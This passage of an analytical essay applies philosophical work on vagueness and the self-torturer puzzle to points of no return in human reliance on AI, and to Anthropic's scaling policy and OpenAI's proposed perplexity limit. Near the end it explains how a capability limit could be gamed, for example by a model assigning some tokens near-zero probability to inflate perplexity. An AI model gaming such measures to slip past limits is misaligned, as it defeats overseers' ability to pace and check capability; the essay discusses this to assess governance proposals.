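The main objection to Williamson's view is that it replaces one mystery with several. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says its defenders must make it credible that sharp cut-offs exist and explain why people lack even a clear idea of what locating one would involve. A pilot knows what would count as finding the limit of the aircraft's range, but nobody can describe a discovery that would establish 91 rather than 92 as the limit of "feasible". Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on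 inexact knowledge*, disputes the margin-for-error principle, arguing that it doesn't govern all inexact knowledge because the argument for it fails where the quantity has the same value in every situation that could easily have arisen.

Supervaluationism avoids hidden boundaries by treating vagueness as a decision about meaning that speakers haven't made. According to Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a vague sentence can be made precise in some ways that make it true and others that make it false, so it is currently neither. Suppose "feasible" could reasonably be made precise as "within L years", for any L from 8 to 12. With 125 or more radiologists, going back is feasible on every such reading, so the statement "going back is feasible" is true. With 83 or fewer, it is feasible on none of them, so the statement is false. With 84 to 124, the statement is neither true nor false.

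On this theory, it is true that some retirement is the last that leaves going back feasible, but not true of any particular retirement that it is the last. The last feasible number is 125 under the 8-year limit, 100 under the 10-year limit and 84 under the 12-year limit. "There is a last feasible number" is true under every limit, while "the last feasible number is 100" is true under only some. The tolerance premise is therefore false, even though no hidden fact settles where it fails.

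Critics find it strange that the statement "there is one" can be true when no particular case makes it true. A supervaluationist who says that there is a last feasible number, but that there isn't really a sharp threshold, seems to be taking the first statement back. Fine has since changed his mind and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, now holds that a case is borderline only relative to a range of cases, so the series can lack a boundary even though no single number of radiologists is borderline in itself.

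Others let truth come in degrees between 0 and 1. Suppose "going back is feasible" is fully true if training takes 8 years or less, fully false if it takes 12 or more, and falls steadily in between. It then has a truth value of 0.5 with 100 radiologists and about 0.475 with 99. On the usual rule, which goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the truth value of an "if ... then" statement is 1 minus any drop in truth from its first part to its second. "If it is feasible with 100, it is feasible with 99" is therefore about 0.975 true. No single retirement lowers the truth value of "going back is feasible" by more than 0.04, which is why each step seems harmless, but 42 in a row take it from fully true to fully false.

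This picture seems natural for reversibility. Chin and colleagues similarly hold that people can lose control in varying degrees, to AI far below superintelligence. But degrees of control don't establish degrees of truth, and it is hard to justify calling a claim true to degree 0.475 rather than 0.48. The philosopher Nicholas Smith calls this the problem of artificial precision, according to a review of *Understanding Vagueness*. A single scale may also be impossible, because there may be no answer to which of two situations is more reversible. For example, one service could go back cheaply but only in fifteen years, while another could do it in five years at ruinous expense.

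Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, sought the solution in how people make judgments. Her example is a row of 50 patches running from red to orange, each just noticeably different from the next. People who judge two neighbours as a pair call both red, but they can tell them apart when judging them singly. Somewhere along the row they switch to "orange" and then apply that word to some patches they had just called red. They never draw a line between two patches they are comparing. An official who reviewed the health service after every retirement might likewise always give the current number of staff the same verdict as the previous number.

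The usual objection is that this explains why people accept the tolerance premise without showing what is wrong with it. The argument is about numbers of radiologists, and it would be just as puzzling if nobody ever compared two numbers. Raffman later gave up the theory and, according to Åkerman's *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words*, now holds that a vague word has many permissible stopping places. Stopping at 100 is arbitrary, since a competent speaker could equally have stopped at 95, but it isn't a mistake. On this view, the sorites argument works only on people who confuse "arbitrary" with "impermissible". Åkerman doubts that the new theory is as compatible with ordinary logic as Raffman intends, since it gives a borderline statement many truth values instead of one.

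None of these philosophers accepts the conclusion that going back stays feasible forever. A few others accept some sorites arguments and hold that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. If the same were true of "feasible", nothing would ever be reversible, not even a handover made five minutes ago, and nobody could plan on that basis.

### Vagueness and uncertainty

More data reduces uncertainty but not vagueness. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of counting a woman's siblings. The count settles whether she has eleven, but it may still be unclear whether she has "many". Most real judgments involve both problems. Someone wondering whether a woman is tall may be unsure both of her height and of how tall a person must be to count as "tall".

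A health service might know only that between 90 and 130 of its radiologists can still work without AI. It can reduce that uncertainty by testing them. Suppose the test shows that exactly 100 can, which means training a new generation will take ten years. People may still disagree about whether that counts as feasible, and more tests wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases that are borderline only by a given method from cases that no inquiry could settle, and the first kind can easily be mistaken for the second. Detectives had trouble telling identical twins apart until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. Similarly, a snake's tail starts where its ribs end, even though the boundary may seem vague. Anyone who calls the point of no return for AI "inherently vague" may also be giving up too early, because nobody has yet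 measured well how fast people relearn a skill or how many can still do a job unaided, and both are matters of fact.

In the radiology example, uncertainty about the retirement rate affects the date of the point of no return far more than vagueness about what counts as "feasible", so an accurate forecast of retirements would be more useful than a perfect definition. If people can't agree whether the limit should be 8 or 12 years, the date could be anywhere from 13.75 to 15.8 years after the retirements begin, a range of about two years. If the limit is fixed at ten years but nobody knows whether 15 or 25 radiologists will retire each year, the range is eight years, from year 12 to year 20.

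### Fixing the terms

Specifying the actor, the means, the acceptable states, the time and the tolerated cost removes most of the vagueness. "Can the service still go back?" has no sharp answer, but "Can it train 400 radiologists within ten years, with its own teachers, each training two people every five years?" has one, which changes from yes to no when the number of teachers falls from 100 to 99. The word "radiologist" is still somewhat vague, since people can be more or less able to work without AI, but a test with a pass mark removes most of that vagueness too.

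A ministry that defines "feasible" as "within ten years" has changed the question. It hasn't discovered what the word meant all along, just as a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen by intending it. The change does little harm, because the ministry wants to know whether it could rebuild the service in time for some purpose, and the precise question helps it find that out better than the vague one did.

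The more troublesome objection is that choosing ten years rather than nine is arbitrary. On Raffman's later view, an arbitrary stopping place can still be permissible. Some choices are also better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists simplicity, fruitfulness and respect for existing usage as the standards for judging a stipulated line. A limit of ten years does well by these standards, while a limit of 300 years would contradict what everyone means by "feasible". There may also be a practical reason for a particular figure, such as a contract with the AI's supplier that expires in ten years.

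Asgeirsson discusses an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecutors to try defendants "within a reasonable time". If a court hears a long series of identical cases, each delayed one day longer than the last, it must at some point dismiss a charge almost exactly like one it has just upheld. A fixed limit would make the law predictable, but Endicott warns that it can also be arbitrary, because it may ignore the reasons for having the law. A rule that counts only radiologists would have this fault if the last 100 all worked in one city, or if none of them could teach.

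A precise limit can therefore be wrong, and people need a way to correct it, but they shouldn't correct it just when it becomes inconvenient. Judges ruling on borderline cases can be swayed by irrelevant things like the weather or the order of cases, and a ministry that reconsiders its limit with 101 radiologists left will be tempted by the AI's convenience. The ministry would do better to review the limit on a preset date and publish the results for 8 and 12 years as well as 10, so that everyone can see how much depends on the choice.

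Redefining a word also can't change the situation. According to Asgeirsson, many philosophers think that a borderline moral question calls for reasons and can't be resolved just by deciding to use words differently. The same applies to reversibility. If a ministry raises its limit from ten years to twenty, it moves its point of no return from year 15 to year 17.5 on paper, but patients wait twice as long for a restored service.

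### A safe zone and a lost zone

Perhaps a warning doesn't need an exact line between reversible and irreversible. Sailors can avoid a reef without knowing exactly where it ends, as long as they know where the water is clearly deep. Similarly, people could agree that going back is clearly feasible with 125 or more radiologists and clearly infeasible with 83 or fewer, then raise the alarm when the number falls below 125, without settling whether going back is feasible at the numbers in between.

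But "clearly feasible" is vague too. If eight years of training is clearly feasible, so is eight years and a day, and a new sorites argument can begin at the edge of the safe zone. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for any theory that puts a buffer between true and false. Twilight separates day from night, for example, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. Adding a zone for "nearly clear" cases would create more vague edges.

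Some philosophers deny that the problem is real. Wright and Raffman point out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Others reply that speakers avoid the phrase only because it is confusing, just as people rarely talk about a million millions.

The service can set up a warning without settling that dispute, because the alarm can go off before the edge of the safe zone. It could be set at 200 radiologists, when training would take five years and nobody would dispute that going back is feasible. Choosing 200 over 199 is still arbitrary, but one retirement at that stage adds only nine days to the training, so the exact number makes little difference. The drawback is that the alarm goes off after 10 years instead of 13.75, and if the service acts on it, it gives up almost four years of relying fully on the AI.

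A situation between the zones shouldn't be treated as reversible by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ferry whose owner concedes that it is a borderline case of "seaworthy". The owner thereby concedes that they don't know it is seaworthy, and they aren't entitled to believe that it is. Likewise, a government that admits it is unclear whether it could still do without AI isn't entitled to assure anyone that it could.

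The zones work well for radiologists because everybody agrees on what to count and the stretch between the zones takes only about two years to cross. Human influence over a whole society is vaguer. Égré notes that for a word like "intelligent", people can disagree about which qualities matter, how to weigh them, and how much is enough. The same is true of "in control". Distinguishing AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence is one of the research priorities that Fujimoto and Benz adopt from the work on gradual disempowerment, but many uses do some of both. With so much to disagree about, the stretch between "clearly in control" and "clearly not" could last for decades, and an alarm set at its start might already have gone off. A narrower question, such as whether a country's hospitals could treat their patients for a month with the AI switched off, leaves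 a much shorter stretch in dispute.

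## Choosing where to stop when no single step seems to matter

A ministry that has set its alarm at 200 radiologists faces a new difficulty when the number falls to 200. Waiting for one more retirement would do almost no harm and would let the ministry rely fully on the AI a little longer. Everyone agrees on what the words mean and how many radiologists are left, but the ministry still has to decide whether to stop at a line it could just as well have drawn one step later. In a famous thought experiment about this kind of choice, a man lets a machine hurt him for money.

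### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can leave it alone or turn it up by one setting and get $10,000. He can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, but settings far apart don't, and the highest ones are excruciating. At the start of each week he may try out the settings without committing to them, so he always knows how the higher ones feel.

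S(n) is a life with the device at setting n and $10,000 × n in the bank. The man prefers S(1) to S(0), S(2) to S(1), and so on up to S(1,000) over S(999), because each step brings money and no pain he can notice. But he also prefers S(0) to S(1,000). If he turns the device up one setting every week, he reaches the top after a little over 19 years, and would then gladly give back all $10 million to undo every step.

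The self-torturer's preferences are circular, which the orthodox theory of rational choice doesn't allow. The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009) explains that the theory requires transitive preferences, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Under the theory, he should also choose the higher of any two neighbouring settings, since he can't tell them apart, but repeating that choice takes him to the highest setting.

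Unlike people who monitor lakes and ocean currents, the self-torturer has perfect measurements and a complete forecast, yet he still ends up somewhere he would pay everything to leave. Better detection can't help him because he lacks a reason to stop, not information. Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes a passage in which Quinn mentions eating one more bite, smoking one more cigarette and wasting one more pleasant hour.

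### Is there a step worth refusing?

Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. He can choose it by comparing settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 100 and 200, rather than neighbouring ones, and picking the one he likes best. When he reaches that setting, he will still prefer the next one. Under the prevailing theory, he may not forgo something he would prefer, all things considered, so Quinn concludes that the theory is mistaken.

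Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence*, deny that every step is harmless. If they are right, the preferences that create the puzzle rest on an error. Two settings can differ in pain even if the man can't feel the difference when he tries one after the other. For example, he might be able to tell setting 251 from 200 but not 250 from 200, which would reveal a difference between 250 and 251.

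Simple arithmetic also favours this view. The whole climb costs him more in pain than it brings him in money, so the average step must cost more than $10,000. Suppose that living at setting n is as bad for him as losing $20 × n²:

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
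| 400 | $4 million | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

The step from 249 to 250 adds $9,980 worth of pain and is just worth taking, but the step from 250 to 251 adds $10,020 worth and isn't. On these figures, the best place to stop is 250, and there is no puzzle. The argument is weakest where it assumes that pain has a price at every setting, exact enough to separate two settings that feel identical. A defender of Quinn can say that the man has no such prices, only the preferences described in the story.

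*Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) offers an answer that doesn't depend on there being a first bad step. It calls a project vague if no definite moment completes it, such as writing a good book in a reasonable time. No single afternoon off prevents the book, but someone who takes every afternoon off will never write it. The self-torturer likewise wants a life without serious pain, and no single step ruins it. Someone with such an aim has to do enough for it over the whole period, even though carrying on never becomes a mistake at any particular moment. The self-torturer may therefore take many steps and must stop at some point, but no rule determines which.

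*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that such aims are graded rather than vague. According to the post, it would be strange for a writer to aim for some blurry level of "good enough", when a better book is always preferable. Likewise, less pain is better at every level. If so, each step makes things slightly worse in one respect, and the man must again weigh a small harm against $10,000. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if the puzzle is only a version of the sorites argument, it gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice, since everybody has to solve the sorites anyway. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's puzzle is separate, but Elson replies that their argument fails even for the self-torturer and doesn't extend to most vague projects.

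Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that each advance would satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he should therefore make every advance. Like Quinn, and like Tenenbaum and Raffman, Portmore refuses to judge a step only by comparing it with the one before. Their dispute with Arntzenius and McCarthy matters a great deal for the theory of rationality but much less for the self-torturer, since both sides would have him stop long before setting 1,000.

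### Keeping to an arbitrary line

Suppose the man planned to stop at setting 250 and has now reached it. The next step still looks better to him. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) considers one approach, which asks when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. People usually have good reason to change a plan when they learn something new. The self-torturer learns nothing new by reaching 250, because he foresaw when he made the plan that he would prefer the next step. If that preference was no reason to plan on going further, it is hard to see why it is a reason to go further now.

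The table suggests a second reason, which doesn't depend on a theory of intentions. Stopping in the wrong place costs him $20 times the square of the distance from 250, so if he stops at 240 or 260, he gives up only $2,000 of a possible $1.25 million. An arbitrary line near 250 is therefore almost as good as the best one. But the thought that one more step does no harm is as persuasive at 251 as it was at 250, and if he acts on it every week, he ends up $11.25 million worse off than if he had stopped at 250.

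This distinguishes good reasons for moving a line from bad ones. A bad reason applies equally well at the next step. If a ministry goes from 200 radiologists to 199 because one retirement changes nothing, it will have the same reason to go to 198. But if a new course lets each teacher train four people in five years instead of two, the ministry has a reason to move its line to 100, where the training would again take five years. That reason doesn't justify going below 100.

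A bad plan isn't worth sticking to. For example, a man who set his limit at 600 before trying any of the settings should lower it. Sticking to a plan makes sense when the original decision was careful and nothing relevant has changed since, so it helps to write down at the start what would count as a relevant change.

Andreou (2006), in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, applies the case to pollution. Andreou argues that environmental damage could happen even without the conflicts of interest usually blamed for it, in which each polluter gains while others bear the harm. Even a society that acted as one person could prefer, at every stage, to accept a negligible amount of pollution for one more convenience, and end up with a ruined environment that it never wanted. To prevent this, even polluters who all agreed with one another would have to commit themselves to a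 limit and treat it as binding when the next small addition seemed harmless.

### When a group doesn't know where the threshold is

Real groups have conflicts of interest, and uncertainty about a threshold makes them much worse. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with students in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each player, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and announced how much they intended to give, but their pledges weren't binding.

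Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Most groups that knew the threshold collected enough to avoid the loss, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and most groups failed.

The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150 chips, an equal share is 15 chips, which costs each player €6. If the others have given their 135, a player who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses more than €15. Nobody gains by giving less as long as the others give their shares, so the players only need to coordinate.

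When the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who gives the chip, and the usual return adds €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs the player €1 and returns €0.20, while the ten players gain €2 in total. All of them would be better off if everyone gave everything, but each does better by holding back, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

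Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, then varied how much the players knew. Behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line. When the range was narrow, groups often avoided the disaster, and when it was wide they almost never did. The payoffs of the 2012 game show where such a line comes from:

| Width of the range, in chips | Return to a player from one more €1 chip |
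|---|---|
| 100 | €0.20 |
| 50 | €0.35 |
| 20 | €0.80 |
| 15 | €1.05 |
| 10 | €1.55 |

Giving an expensive chip pays only if the uncertainty range is narrower than about 16 chips. Scientists who narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would remove four-fifths of the uncertainty without giving anyone a reason to contribute more, whereas narrowing it from 20 to 15 could provide that reason. Better detection can therefore be worth nothing until it brings the range below the cutoff, and then be worth a great deal. The forecasts for the Atlantic circulation, with a range of 70 years, still look too wide, although a game played for a few euros can't show where the cutoff would lie in real negotiations.

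A group that can enforce an agreement doesn't need to find the threshold, because it can require all 200 chips. Each player then pays €11 and gets back €10, for a net loss of €1. If the group knew that the threshold was 150, each player would pay €6 and get back €7.50, so knowing the threshold is worth €2.50 per player. It could be worth as much as €16.50 per player to a group that can't enforce an agreement and whose members give nothing and lose €15 each. A safety margin and good detection can partly replace each other, so people who can't hold one another to a margin need detection far more.

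Unlike people deciding about AI, the students all knew that the threshold existed and what they would lose by crossing it. When people also disagree about whether a threshold exists or what crossing it would do, each person is likely to have even less reason to contribute.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

AI companies have tried to set stopping points in advance on continuous scales. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This was close to Quinn's advice, because Anthropic chose where to stop while that point was still some way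 off, so that it wouldn't have to debate the decision when it got there.

In October 2024, Anthropic loosened its method for measuring how far its models were from its thresholds. It had previously kept a "6x buffer" between its current models and a threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Because its most accurate tests changed so often, the company also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

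On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up its commitment to pause regardless of what other companies do. It gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). The capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report that described the strictest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible".

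In biology, Anthropic's models came to pass most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. It applied the stricter protections anyway as a precaution, but it couldn't use its uncertain findings to persuade other companies and governments to act. One would expect a group to behave this way when nobody knows where the threshold is.

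In the policy itself, Anthropic puts most weight on what other companies do. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore replaced its unconditional commitment with conditional ones. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In other situations it promises less. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that Anthropic may consider pausing even when neither condition holds.

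In a coordination game, a company's promise to be careful if the others are can help them all settle on being careful, but it can also leave each waiting for the others to go first. If every company adopted the second condition and none could yet show strong measures, the condition wouldn't require any of them to delay. The first condition is also weakest in a close race, where no company has a clear lead and the pressure to hurry is probably greatest.

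The change could be a justified revision or the self-torturer's next step. In favour of the first reading, the ambiguity of the tests was new information, and Anthropic made the change before it reached the higher levels, not when it would have had to stop. The argument about competitors is more worrying, because it will apply equally well at every later line for as long as any competitor carries on. The company's defenders can answer that it never made an unconditional commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a staff member's personal commentary on the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy expressly allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the line was never the kind Quinn recommends.

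Some of the remaining thresholds have been hard to define. One concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. In July, the company decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was doing much of the work but overall progress stayed constant because everything else was slowing down. It also admitted that the threshold had proved difficult to put into practice.

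Since then the company has also used waiting periods, which don't require it to recognise a threshold or decide beforehand whether a model is dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it would delay starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It is unclear whether 14 days are enough to discover a problem.

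### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that all the leading companies should share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal left open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it and what would happen to a company that didn't.

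The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If p₁, p₂, ... p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that most techniques for building AI only harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of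 text. If so, progress in prediction is the thing to watch.

A limit set as a single number that companies can calculate is attractive because it leaves little room to argue over whether a company has crossed it, unlike a judgement about whether a model could help a terrorist. But nobody knows which number is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Lewis (2026) makes a related complaint in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. We therefore can't tell how much safety a margin of "10% below the limit" provides.

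Anthropic responded within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer welcomed the proposal, published the company's own figures for loss and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it (Kaplan, 2026). Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. A limit on loss alone would push companies to get more out of that stage, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies can also game the measure. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

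OpenAI's models support the objection about reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity might therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, although pretraining has improved quickly since.

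Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (the 95% range was 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a fixed limit on perplexity would slow the rise in capability without stopping it. A dangerous ability that would otherwise arrive in 12 months would arrive in about 23, or somewhere between 16 and 34.

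Perplexity is easy to game in principle, because one very bad prediction can outweigh many good ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, since it gives some real text a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but a milder version might look like an accident. Suppose a model gives one token in every thousand a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 0.1. Its loss rises by 0.23 and its perplexity by 26%, although its other predictions are unchanged.

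Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when the limit rises. If researchers keep discovering better methods that they aren't allowed to use in training, the unused progress builds up. A company that broke the limit, or waited until others relaxed it, could then catch up very quickly, in one large step instead of a series of small ones. They still support the proposal because the delay itself is valuable and companies could amend a first standard later. They would prefer it to include an independent adjudicator and limits on research into better pretraining methods.

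Limits that are meant to rise also bring back the self-torturer's problem, since each increase will look small compared with the previous level. The requirement to show enough safeguards before raising a limit is the right kind of protection, provided the companies fix the standard of proof before they want the increase. Allowing limits to rise with human abilities is riskier. If people count what a doctor can do with AI's help as human ability, the limit will rise as doctors come to depend on AI. Measuring what people can do without AI would avoid this.

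Even if a limit on capability worked perfectly, reliance on models could still grow. People could keep handing work to models that never improved again, and keep losing the skills to take it back.

### Too early or too late

The main argument for a safety margin is that people who stop too early can usually go further later, while people who stop too late may be unable to turn back. Stopping early still means missing whatever they would have gained by going further, so how wide the margin should be depends on how that loss compares with losing the ability to turn back.

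In the example of the health service that loses between 15 and 25 radiologists a year, the point of no return lies between year 12 and year 20. If every date in that range is equally likely, each year of waiting within it carries a one-in-eight chance of passing that point. Suppose the AI saves €20 million a year as long as nobody trains replacements. If passing the point would cost €1 billion, the expected cost of waiting a year is €125 million, far more than the saving, so the service should start training by year 12. If it would cost only €100 million, the expected cost is €12.5 million, less than the saving, and the service should keep waiting.

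The same figures can be used to calculate what detection is worth. A service that knew the exact date could wait, on average, until year 16. The four extra years would save €80 million, so that is the most it should pay to learn the date. If the range ran from year 2 to year 42, the margin would cost an average of 20 years of savings, or €400 million, and detection would be worth five times as much. A margin is a cheap replacement for detection unless the range is wide and the benefit of going further is large.

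For AI as a whole, people disagree about how much harm stopping early would do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose great benefits in medicine and other fields. Ending the pause would not help someone who had already died of a disease that AI would have cured, and it might not help a country that had already lost a decisive race. If so, stopping early can also do irreversible harm, which reduces the asymmetry between stopping too early and stopping too late. Amodei nevertheless wants development to slow down at this stage, and has proposed a law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The argument about authoritarian states applies to one company or country that stops alone and is far weaker against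 a limit that everyone keeps, though the lost benefits count against both.

To keep a margin, people also have to know that they are still on the safe side of it, which has become difficult for AI capability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how companies once cited their models' failures on tests as evidence that the models were not dangerous. By early 2026, according to the post, models were doing so well on the remaining tests that companies could rarely do this. A company that wants to use such tests to keep a margin has to stop while its models still clearly fail them, and it is already too late to do so with the biological tests that Anthropic could run quickly.

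A margin in human skill is easier to keep because people can check it directly. However capable the models become, a health service can keep 200 radiologists practised at reading X-rays without AI and test them every year. It has to pay their salaries even in years when AI could do the work more cheaply, and in each of those years someone will point out that 199 radiologists would be enough.
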